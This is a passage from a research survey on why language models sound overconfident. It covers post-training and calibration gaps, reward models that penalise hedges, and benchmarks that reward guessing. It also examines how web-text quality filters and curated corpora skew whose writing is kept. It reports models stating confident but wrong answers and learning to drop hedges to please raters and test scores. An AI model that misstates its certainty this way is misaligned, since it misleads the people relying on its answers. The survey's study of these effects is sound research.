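| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% → 83.2% | 4.0 → 13.7 | 40.4 → 67.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% → 58.1% | 6.2 → 42.1 | 45.6 → 71.3 |
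| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% → 74.5% | 10.3 → 24.5 | 52.1 → 67.7 |

All six models answered more questions correctly after post-training, but their probabilities became less reliable. The average gap rose by 15.8 points, of which post-training itself accounted for about 13 and the chat format for the rest. Within the chat format, a model's confidence in an answer was also 16 to 27 points higher on average, depending on how the researchers measured confidence, when they presented the answer as the model's own reply instead of the user's suggestion.

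The last column shows that base models, like post-trained ones, can be poorly calibrated. For these figures, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the model each of the four options in turn and asked how likely that option was to be correct. Only one option in four is correct, so a model that always answered "93%" would have a gap of 68 points, about the same as the larger Qwen and Gemma models after post-training. The base models had gaps of 17 to 52 points. They were well calibrated in the probabilities they assigned to their answers, but not in the percentages they stated.

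Web text is a plausible cause of this. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite an earlier suggestion that models imitate the way people express certainty, and people seldom put honest percentages on their claims. A simpler possibility is that base models, which have no training in following instructions, print percentages that have little to do with the question.

Some kinds of post-training harm calibration more than others. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B, another open model. The version trained to imitate example answers was still fairly well calibrated, but the version further trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers was badly miscalibrated. This fits their theory, because imitating examples uses the same loss as pretraining, while learning from preferences does not.

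The base model's better calibration is hard to recover afterwards. A developer could check the probability the base model assigns to the assistant's answers. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested this with five Qwen3 models and found it a worse guide than asking the assistant the same question several times and checking whether its answers agreed.

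Most of the overconfidence in a model's answer probabilities, then, comes from post-training. Overconfident writing on the web seems to influence these probabilities much less than one would expect from reading it. But both web text and post-training affect the model's wording.

### Raters who dislike hedging

Many assistants learn partly from human raters, who compare two answers and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer, and then train the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters dislike hedged answers, the assistant will learn to avoid hedging.

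Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for such a dislike at several stages of this process in *Relying on the Unreliable*. They tested models from 2023, so the results are dated, but learning from preferences is still common. When asked to express their certainty, base models in the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families used more hedges than boosters, while the versions trained on human feedback did the opposite.

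The researchers then had a publicly available reward model score short replies to questions about capital cities. Plain statements averaged 4.03, replies with boosters (expressions of certainty) 0.82, and replies with hedges −1.86. Both kinds of marker lowered the score, but hedges lowered it by nearly twice as much.

Human raters showed a milder version of the same preference. In the comparison datasets behind that reward model, hedges appeared in 4.47% of the answers raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. Boosters were also slightly less common in chosen answers (2.72% against 2.95%), so the raters favored less hedging but not more emphatic certainty.

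The raters' choices may have been partly reasonable. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine chat models to indicate their certainty on exam questions, answers with hedges were right 32% of the time and answers with boosters 53%. A rater who rejects hedged answers will therefore reject more wrong answers than right ones, even with no prejudice against doubt. We can't tell from the preference data whether raters were responding to accuracy or to wording. The reward model's scores are better evidence of a bias against the wording itself, because the replies it scored contained phrases such as "I think it's" but named no city, so they couldn't be right or wrong.

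An assistant can sound certain without using boosters such as "I'm sure". In another experiment, 25 people saw the beginning of a reply to a difficult question about a capital city and decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements with boosters. When the reply contained a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. An assistant that learns to drop its hedges will therefore sound certain to most readers.

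### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues put more of the blame on the tests that developers use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing never scores worse on average than "I don't know". Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

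They propose that a test should state a confidence threshold *t* in its instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs nine points. A model that is right 70% of the time, like Tetlock's experts when they felt 90% sure, would lose two points per question on average and should decline to answer.

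The argument shows that tests reward guessing, but not how much this affects models. Developers care about more than test scores, and some already reward models for admitting ignorance. The incentive also explains guessing better than it explains confident wording. A test that checks only whether the answer is "Nouakchott" gives the same point for "Nouakchott" and "I think it's Nouakchott", so a model could hedge every answer without losing points. The raters' dislike of hedges better explains why it doesn't.

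### How recent models word their mistakes

There are few public measurements of calibration for the newest assistants. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them. They describe this check as an illustration, not a full survey, but the missing results mean that outsiders mostly have to rely on tests of open models.

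Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open models in May 2026 for *Wrong with Confidence*, the most detailed recent test of wording. Each question had a complete version and one missing a crucial detail. A question about Geronimo's tribe, for example, became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two researchers recorded whether each answer was right and whether it contained a hedge, though the models had not been asked to express doubt.

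| | Models' answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong answers without a hedge | 75.3% |
| Wrong answers with a hedge | 24.7% |
| Right answers with a hedge | 11.1% |
| Hedged answers that were wrong | 64.0% |
| Unhedged answers that were wrong | 40.2% |

The models hedged more than twice as often when they were wrong, but hedging was still a weak signal of error. A reader shown one right and one wrong answer at random, and judging by wording alone, would identify the wrong one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Only 2.1% of the wrong answers contained emphatic words such as "definitely". Nearly all the other unhedged wrong answers were plain or mildly qualified statements.

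When the crucial detail was missing, the models asked for it or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they did answer, they were wrong 52% of the time, compared with 39% for complete questions. The missing detail hardly changed how often they hedged their wrong answers. They hedged 27% of them for incomplete questions and 22% for complete ones, a difference that chance could easily explain.

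Sadi and colleagues told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging. They also used the lowest available reasoning settings. Another limitation is that nobody asked people the same questions. If web users who answer trivia questions hedge an even smaller share of their mistakes than the models do, the study would be evidence against the idea that the models copied the web's overconfidence.

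When a model does hedge, the same phrase can mean different things on different subjects. In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) measured how often seven models, including GPT-4o, were right when they used phrases such as "fairly certain". The models answered seven sets of questions on topics that included medicine, law and arithmetic. A phrase's accuracy on one part of a question set predicted its accuracy on the rest of that set to within about 8 points on average, but predictions for a different set were off by about 18 points.

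Even the ranking of the phrases changed between sets, so a phrase that signalled more confidence than another in one subject could signal less in the next. People vary similarly, and a model trained on text in which lawyers and programmers use "fairly certain" differently might learn to vary too. But more accurate models were more consistent, so newer ones may do better.

### Opinions before and after post-training

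Post-training can also change which opinions a model favours. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Shibani Santurkar and colleagues put questions from US opinion polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, four of them base models and five trained with human feedback. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the possible answers with the share of Americans in various groups who had chosen each one.

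The base models' answers were closest to those of moderates and people on low incomes, while the answers of OpenAI's feedback-trained models were closer to those of liberals with degrees and high incomes. Post-training moved the models' opinions from one group toward another, so the web's skew did not determine the assistants' opinions by itself. All nine models are long out of date, so we can't infer the opinions of current assistants from this comparison.

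Surveys may also be a poor measure of a model's opinions. The paper acknowledges that the format of a question can affect a model's answers. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 and found that rewording the questions accounted for more of the variation in the chat version's answers than in the base version's. Changing a few words in a question could therefore make an assistant's views appear closer to those of a different group of voters.

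Polling a base model is also difficult because the model predicts which letter would come next on a page with a question and lettered options, and most such pages are exams, quizzes and questionnaires. Its answer may differ from the view it would express when continuing a newspaper column, a sermon or a letter to a friend, since each of these draws on a different mixture of voices. To find a base model's default opinions, researchers would have to let it write freely in many contexts and count the views it expresses.

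## What quality filters keep and remove

A base model learns the mixture of voices in its training text, so developers can change what it learns by discarding pages before training, and most discard many of them. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), a report on a corpus built from the same material, the English corpus FineWeb has 15 trillion tokens after one round of filtering. FineWeb-Edu, made by filtering those pages again for educational value, has 1.3 trillion. No team could read so many pages, so developers use programs called quality filters to choose which ones to keep.

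Quality filters work mainly from the text of a page. They can check its length, its vocabulary and how closely it resembles a set of examples. They remove whichever voices do badly on those checks, so they may keep ranting and boasting and remove good sense.

### Rules about length, repetition and language

The simplest filters are fixed rules. The best-known rules are those DeepMind wrote for Gopher, its 2021 language model, and other developers have copied them. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) reproduced these rules and counted how many pages each one removes from a large sample of English-language websites.

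To pass, a page must have between 50 and 100,000 words, averaging three to ten characters each. More than 80% of its words must contain a letter, and it must include at least two of eight common words, such as "the", "of" and "with". Other rules reject pages with too many bullet points or hash signs, or too much repeated text. For example, duplicate lines can't make up more than 30% of a page. The length rule removed 20% of the sample, the repetition rules 13% and the common-word rule 10%, with some pages failing more than one.

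These rules remove menus, lists of keywords and half-loaded pages. They may also remove a song with a long chorus, or a widow's two-sentence reply on a bereavement forum if it has its own page. The popular posts that harmed Llama in the "brain rot" experiment were under 30 tokens long, so a page with only one of them would fail the length rule, but a page with fifty might pass.

Most developers of English models also run a program that estimates how likely a page is to be in English, and keep only pages that reach a minimum score. Meta required 0.5 for its first LLaMA model and FineWeb required 0.65, while Google, using a different program, required 0.99 for C4. A page that mixes English with another language gets a lower score, and an English page full of foreign names may too.

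### Resemblance to a reference corpus

Fixed rules can't separate good essays from bad ones, so many developers train a classifier to distinguish a reference corpus of text they consider good from a random sample of crawled pages. The classifier learns which words and phrases are more common in the reference corpus. It then gives each new page a score from 0 to 1, the estimated probability that the page came from that corpus.

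OpenAI's reference corpus for GPT-3, which served as its examples of good writing, consisted of Wikipedia, books and WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues found that 1% of the 311,000 web domains in an open copy of WebText supplied 75% of its documents, with the BBC and The Guardian at the top. They also cite a 2016 survey in which most Reddit users were men and 59% were between 18 and 29. Young men's tastes therefore shaped the collection, and professional journalists wrote much of it.

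OpenAI did not simply keep every page above some score. For each page, its program drew a random number from a Pareto distribution with the parameter α set to 9, and kept the page if the number was greater than 1 minus the page's score. Such draws are usually close to zero and occasionally much larger. In the version of the distribution that starts at zero, the probability that a draw exceeds *x* is (1 + *x*)⁻⁹, so a page with score *s* is kept with probability

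(2 − *s*)⁻⁹

| Classifier's score | Chance of keeping the page |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 42% |
| 0.7 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 0.2 | 0.5% |
| 0 | 0.2% |

The random draw lets in very few pages unlike the reference corpus. In Lucy and colleagues' sample, nine pages in ten scored below 0.2 on a rebuilt version of this classifier, so each would have had less than one chance in 200 of being kept.

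Perplexity is another measure of resemblance. A developer trains a small language model on Wikipedia and has it predict each word of a crawled page from the four words before it. The perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per word. A perplexity of 200 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 200 equally likely words. Pages that resemble Wikipedia have low perplexity, and developers may keep the third or two thirds of pages with the lowest scores.

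Two filters with the same reference corpus can disagree. Lucy and colleagues sorted websites into 50 topics and compared how a Wikipedia classifier and a Wikipedia perplexity filter ranked the topics. The rank correlation was only 0.38. The perplexity filter's ranking correlated much more strongly with that of a program for identifying English (0.86).

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, give a formula that helps explain the disagreement. If *r* is the probability of a page under the reference corpus divided by its probability under the crawl, a perfect classifier trained on equal numbers of each gives the page a score of

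*r* / (*r* + 1)

Suppose one kind of page makes up 10% of the reference corpus and 10% of the web, while another makes up 1% of the reference corpus and 0.1% of the web. The classifier gives the first kind a score of 0.5 and the second 0.91, although the first is ten times as common in the reference corpus. Perplexity doesn't depend on how common a kind of page is on the web, but the classifier gives lower scores to pages that are typical of the web. These include ordinary people's pages, so the classifier can penalise them even if the reference corpus contains plenty like them.

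The reference texts that quality filters use as examples of good writing have changed since GPT-3. For DCLM, a widely used corpus from 2024, the classifier's examples come from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and OpenHermes, a set of example requests and answers. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) describes the combined examples as mostly conversations with GPT-4, so an assistant's answers are now part of the standard for judging human writing. *MiniCPM4* (2025) describes a small model whose developers choose reference texts by checking whether training on them improves a language model, which in effect defines good text as text that raises benchmark scores. Their selection also includes the Reddit forum and textbook-style passages written by language models.

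### Ratings by a language model

FineWeb-Edu's developers trained its filter on ratings instead of a reference corpus. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a model that uses FineWeb-Edu, says that Llama 3 70B produced 450,000 ratings of web documents' educational value, on a scale from 0 to 5. The developers trained a much smaller model to predict these ratings, because running Llama 3 70B on the whole web would cost too much. FineWeb-Edu contains the pages that the smaller model scored at 3 or above. A looser version, with a threshold of 2, has 5.4 trillion tokens.

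In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested whether FineWeb-Edu's classifier scores pages on what they teach or on their style. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to change only the presentation and keep the information. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6% of the pages went from a score of 2 or lower to one that passes the threshold of 3. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas they checked. Two similar classifiers from Nvidia showed the same pattern.

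The rewriting model may have corrected mistakes or made some pages clearer, so part of the increase may be deserved. The researchers also acknowledge that automatic rewriting is noisy. Still, the experiment suggests that an author can fail the filter for not writing like an encyclopaedia, even with the same knowledge as one who passes. The classifier also processes only 512 tokens, a few hundred words, so a long page that starts with a chatty anecdote may fail before the classifier reaches the useful part.

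Llama's ratings seem generous. Three students independently rated each of 100 pages by the same criteria, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. However, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

### A GPT-3 filter applied to school newspapers

To find out whose writing a filter removes, researchers need to know something about the writers. Gururangan and colleagues used the websites of American high-school newspapers, which they could link to census data through each school's ZIP code. They rebuilt GPT-3's quality classifier from OpenAI's description and used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 schools, published between 2010 and 2019.

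Articles from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. Each factor had a small effect once the researchers controlled for the others. The average score rose by one percentage point with any of these changes:

- 14 percentage points more of the county's population living in urban areas
- 17 percentage points more adults with a degree
- a doubling of home values
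- a quadrupling of the number of students

One school might have 400 students and be in a wholly rural county where a fifth of adults have degrees and the typical home costs $150,000. Another might have 1,600 students and be in a wholly urban county where three fifths of adults have degrees and the typical home costs $600,000. Based on these coefficients, the second school's average score would be 12.5 points higher. If every article had its school's average score, OpenAI's rule would keep the second school's articles at 1.8 to 2.9 times the rate of the first's, depending on where the two schools fall on the scale.

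All the factors together explain only 14% of the variation in schools' average scores, so a rural school may easily outscore an urban one. The sample also covers only schools that used one website template. The tilt exists in this sample, but it is much too weak for anyone to guess a writer's background from the score.

Subject matter had larger effects. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points (0.35) higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher than those about food. At the same length and in the same style, a review of the canteen might score 0.40 and a column about Trump 0.75. At those scores, OpenAI's rule would keep 1.5% of the reviews and 13% of the columns. Doubling an article's length raised its score by nine points, while using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by five.

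Gururangan and colleagues then compared the filter's scores with human judgments of quality. They found no significant difference in scores between 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated unreliable. In 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, examiners' grades correlated only weakly with the filter's scores (*r* = 0.12), and the essay question mattered far more to those scores. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate scored much higher than those on whether to travel in a group, a question that invites people to describe their own experiences.

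The team also scored Pulitzer Prize-winning works. Non-fiction and novels did well, but poetry and plays scored lower than amateur fan fiction. The prize-winning books and the filter's reference corpus came partly from the same collection, so some of the books may have been in the corpus, which would raise their scores. On this evidence, the filter measures how much a text resembles published prose on certain subjects, and it does little to screen out false claims written in a professional style.

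### Ten filters on ten million websites

High-school journalists are an unusual group, and *AboutMe* covers a much wider range of writers. It contains 10.3 million websites that each have a page describing whoever runs them. Lucy and colleagues used these descriptions to identify each site's subject, its location, and whether it belongs to an organisation or an individual. For individuals, they also used a language model to extract roles that people gave themselves, such as "teacher" or "mother". They then ran ten filters on one other page from each site.

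The table shows who would benefit if a developer kept only the top tenth of all pages, and who would lose if they cut only the bottom tenth. Every figure would be 10% if the filter ignored people's roles.

| Reference corpus | Pages kept when only the top tenth survives | Pages lost when the bottom tenth goes |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books | Correspondents 38%, essayists 34%, historians 34% | Home inspectors 33%, realtors 24% |
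| Reddit-linked pages only | Game developers 43%, data scientists 35% | Home inspectors 31%, realtors 26% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Correspondents 32%, mayors 30% | Quilters 25%, home inspectors 24% |
| Wikipedia only | Sopranos 33%, conductors 32% | Wedding planners 21%, dental assistants 20% |

The pages that score highest largely resemble the filters' reference corpora. For example, Reddit users link to pages about games and software, and Wikipedia has many articles on classical musicians. People in more prestigious occupations scored slightly higher on average with all of these filters.

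Home inspectors know a lot about what goes wrong in houses, and a corpus would be worse without that knowledge. But much of what they publish may be advertising for their services, which a developer has reason to remove. The study doesn't separate the informative pages from the advertising. It found that pages with more of a role's own vocabulary tended to score higher if the filter already favoured the role, and gained nothing or lost further if it didn't. Writing in more detail about damp therefore probably wouldn't help an inspector's page pass the filter.

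Under every filter, individuals' pages passed more often than organisations' pages. Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite, because organisations can afford editors. The Gopher rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. Organisations' pages are shorter and more repetitive, with fewer common words, and many are little more than lists of products. The difference hardly changes the overall balance. Individuals ran 25.2% of the sites and would account for 25.9% of the pages left after the Gopher rules.

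Pages from Asia scored lower than pages from elsewhere, especially on the filters that identify English. One of these filters was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from an Eastern Asian site as one from a Northern European site. This is partly because 29% of Eastern Asian sites were about industrial equipment and similar goods, which scored low everywhere. But Asian pages still had the lowest scores for English after the researchers controlled for topic and length. Some were bilingual, and others were in English but contained local names that the filter misclassified as another language.

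The real loss is probably larger, because the sample excluded any page that one of the language programs had scored at 0.5 or below. For example, the study may have left out an Indian engineer's page that explains a pump in English but includes a paragraph in Hindi for local customers.

Lucy and colleagues tested each filter separately, but developers usually apply several in a row. If a group's pages pass each of three filters at 80% of everyone else's rate, and the filters act independently, they pass all three at about 51% of everyone else's rate. Small differences in pass rates can therefore compound, unless the filters all reject the same pages.

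### How newer filters change topic and format

The filters in *AboutMe* predate FineWeb-Edu and DCLM. Wettig and colleagues studied these two newer filters by sorting 200 billion tokens of English web text into 24 topics and 24 formats. They then compared the 30 billion tokens that each filter scored highest with the original mixture. They sorted the pages with a classifier trained on a language model's labels, so some pages are in the wrong category.

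| Share of text | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu filter | DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Formats* | | | |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Comments and forum discussions | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Essays, editorials, memoirs and similar non-fiction | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| Encyclopaedic articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |
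| Transcripts of speech | 2.5% | 1.7% | 5.1% |
| Spam and advertisements | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| User reviews | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| *Topics* | | | |
| Politics | 7.9% | 8.5% | 12.4% |
| Health | 6.5% | 14.3% | 7.6% |
| Family, friends and relationships | 4.8% | 1.3% | 4.4% |
| Science and technology | 4.1% | 15.8% | 8.4% |

FineWeb-Edu's filter greatly increases the share of encyclopaedic and academic writing. DCLM's filter raises the share of comment sections by half and doubles the share of transcribed speech, perhaps because its reference corpus is full of questions and replies.

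Each filter keeps 15% of the text overall, so the share it keeps of a category is 15% times the category's share of the text after filtering, divided by its share before. FineWeb-Edu's filter keeps 63% of encyclopaedic articles but only about 4% of writing about family, friends and relationships, close to the 3% it keeps of spam. Personal relationships are among the subjects on which people most often need good judgment and can't look up the answer. A filter that selects for educational value will tend to keep a page about volcanoes and drop one about a quarrel between sisters, however wise it is. DCLM's filter keeps about 14% of writing about relationships, close to its overall rate.

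Most of the improvement from FineWeb-Edu's filter comes from these changes in topic and format. Wettig and colleagues matched the filter's mix of topics and formats but chose pages at random within each combination, and recovered 84% of its improvement in average test scores. The same procedure recovered only 35% of the improvement from DCLM's filter, which must depend more on which pages it selects within each combination.

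### What filtering gains

Developers filter web crawls because they contain a lot of rubbish. Gururangan and colleagues, who are critical of filters, list duplicated privacy policies, stray code, pornography and hate speech among the things developers have to remove. A model trained mostly on such pages would have less of other people's writing to learn from, whether or not that writing was wise.

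Filtered text also produces more capable models. Wettig and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens each and averaged their scores on nine tests of knowledge, science and common sense. The model trained on text that had passed only the basic rules scored 51.6%. FineWeb-Edu's filter raised this to 54.2% and DCLM's to 55.1%.

The gain was uneven. With FineWeb-Edu's filter, accuracy rose by almost ten points on the easier of two science tests, but fell from 57.5% to 56.0% on a test about how everyday situations continue and from 49.9% to 47.9% on one about social situations. DCLM's filter raised both of those scores. The drops with FineWeb-Edu's filter are what you would expect from cutting so much writing about family and friends, but they are small and each comes from a single training run. When the researchers rebalanced topics and formats before applying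 FineWeb-Edu's filter, the average rose further to 56.2%, so the filter's own mixture isn't the best one even for these tests.

Nait Saada and colleagues argue that quality filters help mainly by removing bad text, and less by finding text that resembles the reference corpus. As they filtered more strictly, models usually did better on a school science test but often got worse at predicting the reference corpus. In another experiment, they built a reference corpus large enough to train on directly. A model trained on that corpus scored 50.1%, while a model trained on web pages that a classifier had selected by comparison with that corpus scored 53.8%. The models were mostly small, and the team relied heavily on one test.

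This is a good defence of mild filtering. If the benefit comes from removing the worst pages, a developer can get much of it without keeping only the top tenth, the cutoff that most increases the share of journalists and essayists. Severe filtering can also harm a model. Gururangan and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Leo Gao in which filtering aggressively with a GPT-3-style filter worsened results on other tasks. Lucy and colleagues cite *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, by Shayne Longpre and others, for a similar warning about filters that don't suit the task. A strong filter such as FineWeb-Edu's does raise benchmark scores by a few points, but it removes most of the pages.

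### Which skews do filters correct?

Filters clearly reduce commercial persuasion. Both newer filters cut product pages by at least 60%, and those pages probably contain many claims made with unjustified certainty.

Quality filters differ in how they affect the amount of opinion. Personal blogs, comments, reviews and the essay category, which includes editorials and memoirs, together made up 39.7% of Wettig and colleagues' text before filtering. FineWeb-Edu's filter reduced this to 34.5%, and DCLM's raised it to 50.6%. Not everything in these formats is opinion, but most opinion on the web is probably in one of them. FineWeb-Edu's filter also shifts the balance from amateurs to professionals, since it doubles the essay category's share while cutting the other three. Tetlock's overconfident experts would have written for the formats that gain. Opinion text slightly raised benchmark scores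 in Myntti and colleagues' experiment, so developers have little incentive to reverse this shift.

These filters mostly leave the concentration of authorship unchanged, because they score each page separately and don't count how many others the same person wrote. They will keep most of a prolific columnist's work if her prose resembles the reference corpus and remove most of it if her style is odd. Filtering could therefore leave fewer independent voices, but none of these studies counted authors or recorded their sex. The school newspaper results suggest that a GPT-3-style filter slightly worsens the existing tilt toward wealth and education.

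Quality filters have mixed effects on writing for an audience. The length rule removes isolated short posts, including many written for quick approval. But filters trained on Reddit links or Reddit answers score pages partly by Reddit users' taste, even when the people who wrote them never used Reddit.

Language filters deliberately add to the over-representation of English, and they unintentionally favor English from Europe and North America. None of the studies in this section measured how filtering changes the age of the text. FineWeb-Edu's filter roughly quadruples the share of pages about history, but those pages can be recent writing about the past. Its classifier could well give a scanned pamphlet from 1840 a low score because of its spelling and long sentences.

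Filters can't restore stories that nobody recorded. A strict filter might strengthen the bias toward success, because FineWeb-Edu's filter more than triples the share of academic writing, and journals publish positive results more readily than negative ones. But academic and educational pages also include explanations of publication bias. The studies didn't measure whether those explanations or reports of positive results gained more.

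The most important gap in the evidence concerns overconfidence. None of these studies measured whether text that passes a filter is better calibrated than text that fails. The closest result is from the test on news articles, in which the rebuilt GPT-3 filter failed to separate reliable outlets from unreliable ones. But calibration depends on how confident a text sounds as well as how accurate it is, so an unreliable outlet that expresses doubt may still be well calibrated.

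The penalty for first- and second-person pronouns may also make the remaining text sound more certain. In Zhou and colleagues' Stack Exchange answers, about two thirds of both the hedges and the boosters were "I think" or "I know", so a filter that removed sentences containing "I" would remove both at about the same rate. Plain statements, which readers tend to trust about as much as emphatic ones, would make up more of what remained. Encyclopaedic style has the same effect, because a writer who changes "I think the bridge dates from the 1820s" to "The bridge dates from the 1820s" sounds surer without any new evidence. However, the newer filters also increase the share of academic writing, where authors often hedge with "may" and "suggests", which don't need the first person.

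Researchers could adapt Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's method to test, with few resources, whether a quality filter selects for confidence. They would take pages whose claims are known to be true or false, have a model add hedges to one copy of each page and remove them from another, and compare the filter's scores. If the unhedged copies scored higher whether or not their claims were true, that would show the filter does select for confidence.

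## Curated, reweighted and rewritten data

A quality filter can only choose among the pages a crawler has saved. Developers can also add text from libraries and archives, train a model on some sources more often than others, label each page with its source, or have another model rewrite the pages. These methods can address skews that filters leave in place, but they all depend on someone's idea of what good text is.

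### Old books and public records

Three open collections from June 2025 draw on sources that their makers chose themselves. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) contains about two trillion tokens in dozens of languages. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) contains eight terabytes of mostly English text from 30 sources. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) contains 983,004 volumes from Harvard's library, or 242 billion tokens. Common Corpus and the Common Pile admit only text that is free of copyright or that its owner has licensed for anyone to reuse. The Harvard collection includes only books with no known copyright.

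| Part of Common Corpus | Contents | Tokens (billions) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Culture | Old books and newspapers | 886 | 44% |
| Open Government | Patents, laws, court records, company filings | 407 | 20% |
| Open Code | Computer programs | 283 | 14% |
| Open Science | Papers and theses | 281 | 14% |
| Open Web | Wikipedia, Stack Exchange, YouTube transcripts | 73 | 4% |
| Open Semantic | Facts from the Wikidata database, written out as text | 68 | 3% |

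Very little of Common Corpus duplicates an ordinary web corpus. Langlais and colleagues found that, among the 1,000 largest domains in FineWeb, fewer than 1% of the domains and 2% of the pages overlapped with Common Corpus.

Old books and newspapers directly correct the tilt toward recent text. At least 370 billion tokens of Common Corpus come from newspapers, including American ones published between 1690 and 1963. About a third of the books Harvard scanned have no usable date. Of the rest, 89% were published between 1820 and 1920, and more than half between 1880 and 1910.

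But libraries are selective too. To have a book in Harvard's collection, a person in 1880 needed an education, time to write, a publisher and a librarian who wanted the book. Cargnelutti and colleagues used a small classifier to sort the volumes by subject. Language and literature was the largest category, at 24%, followed by law, a combined category of philosophy, psychology and religion, and then science. Agriculture has more volumes than medicine, but landowners and scientists presumably wrote more of the agricultural books than farm labourers did.

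The mix of languages in these collections reflects what European and American libraries collected. Common Corpus contains 36 billion tokens of Latin, 2.2 billion of Chinese and 0.46 billion of Hindi, so it has about 78 times as much Latin as Hindi. In the Harvard collection, English makes up 44% of the tokens, close to its share of Common Crawl, and German and French together make up 31%.

Copyright law also affects how old the text in each language is. When Kandpal and colleagues collected their data in late 2024, American law let anyone copy books from before 1929. In most of Europe, copyright lasts for 70 years after the author's death, and death dates are hard to find. Common Corpus therefore includes only titles from before 1884 in its Spanish books, its Dutch text and many smaller European collections. An author who published in 1884 and lived another 70 years would have died in 1954,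 and the copyright would have expired in 2024. The Spanish books make up about a third of the corpus's Spanish text. A model trained on Common Corpus could learn about marriage from English books of the 1920s and Spanish books of the 1870s.

Old text isn't obviously less confident than new text. Newspapers in 1890 printed political predictions and advertisements for patent medicines. None of the three teams measured whether the older writers were better calibrated than today's columnists.

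The teams also treat offensive passages differently. Cargnelutti and colleagues leave them in and warn users about racist, sexist and colonial language. Langlais and colleagues screen them with a toxicity classifier they trained on two million examples labelled by a language model. Screening is a sensible precaution, but it applies current standards to old books, which are valuable mainly because their writers didn't share current assumptions. The classifier may also remove writing by people who argued against slavery, since they had to describe it.

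### What an open licence selects

An open collection includes living authors' work only if the law or a licence allows it. American federal employees' official writing is automatically free of copyright. Many scientists publish under open licences because their funders insist on it, programmers do so by custom, and Wikipedia requires it. A woman who blogs about looking after her mother automatically holds full copyright and has probably never thought about licences. Her page is excluded even if she would have allowed reuse.

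To collect web pages for the Common Pile, Kandpal and colleagues searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for pages with an open-licence marker. Many of the matches were false, for example because the licence covered only one photograph, so they manually checked the 1,000 domains with the most text and kept those where the licence covered everything. A small personal site with the right licence could therefore be excluded because it had too little text.

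Institutions supply much of the text in some curated corpora. Patents are the second-largest source in the Common Pile, and patent office documents make up 10% of Common Corpus. Wikipedia is also selective. Its editors are mostly men, and its rules require published coverage of a subject before it can have an article, so people whom journalists and academics have ignored are usually missing.

Some of the institutional text is valuable for learning judgment. The Common Pile includes 40 million pages of American court decisions and the debates of the British House of Commons since 1918. Judges have to explain why they rejected the losing argument, and those who disagree often publish a dissent. Politicians perform for an audience, but the record of a debate contains both sides. The Common Pile also includes some speech, transcribed from over 470,000 hours of video on about 2,000 YouTube channels.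 These sources are small next to the patents. In Common Corpus, two collections of American court records contain 36 billion tokens, while text from the patent office contains 200 billion.

Choosing respectable sources removes a lot of boasting and advertising, but also a lot of writing about ordinary life. Kandpal and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens each from several corpora. The model trained on a filtered, reweighted version of the Common Pile beat those trained on other open collections in every test. It also beat the FineWeb model on two tests of school and academic knowledge. But on three tests of common sense it did significantly worse than models trained on FineWeb, the Pile or OSCAR, a lightly filtered web corpus. The researchers suggest that the Common Pile lacks relevant text, such as, for one of the tests, personal blogs, tutorials and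 writing about hobbies and sports. FineWeb-Edu's filter showed a similar pattern on a smaller scale.

### Publishers who block crawlers or sell access

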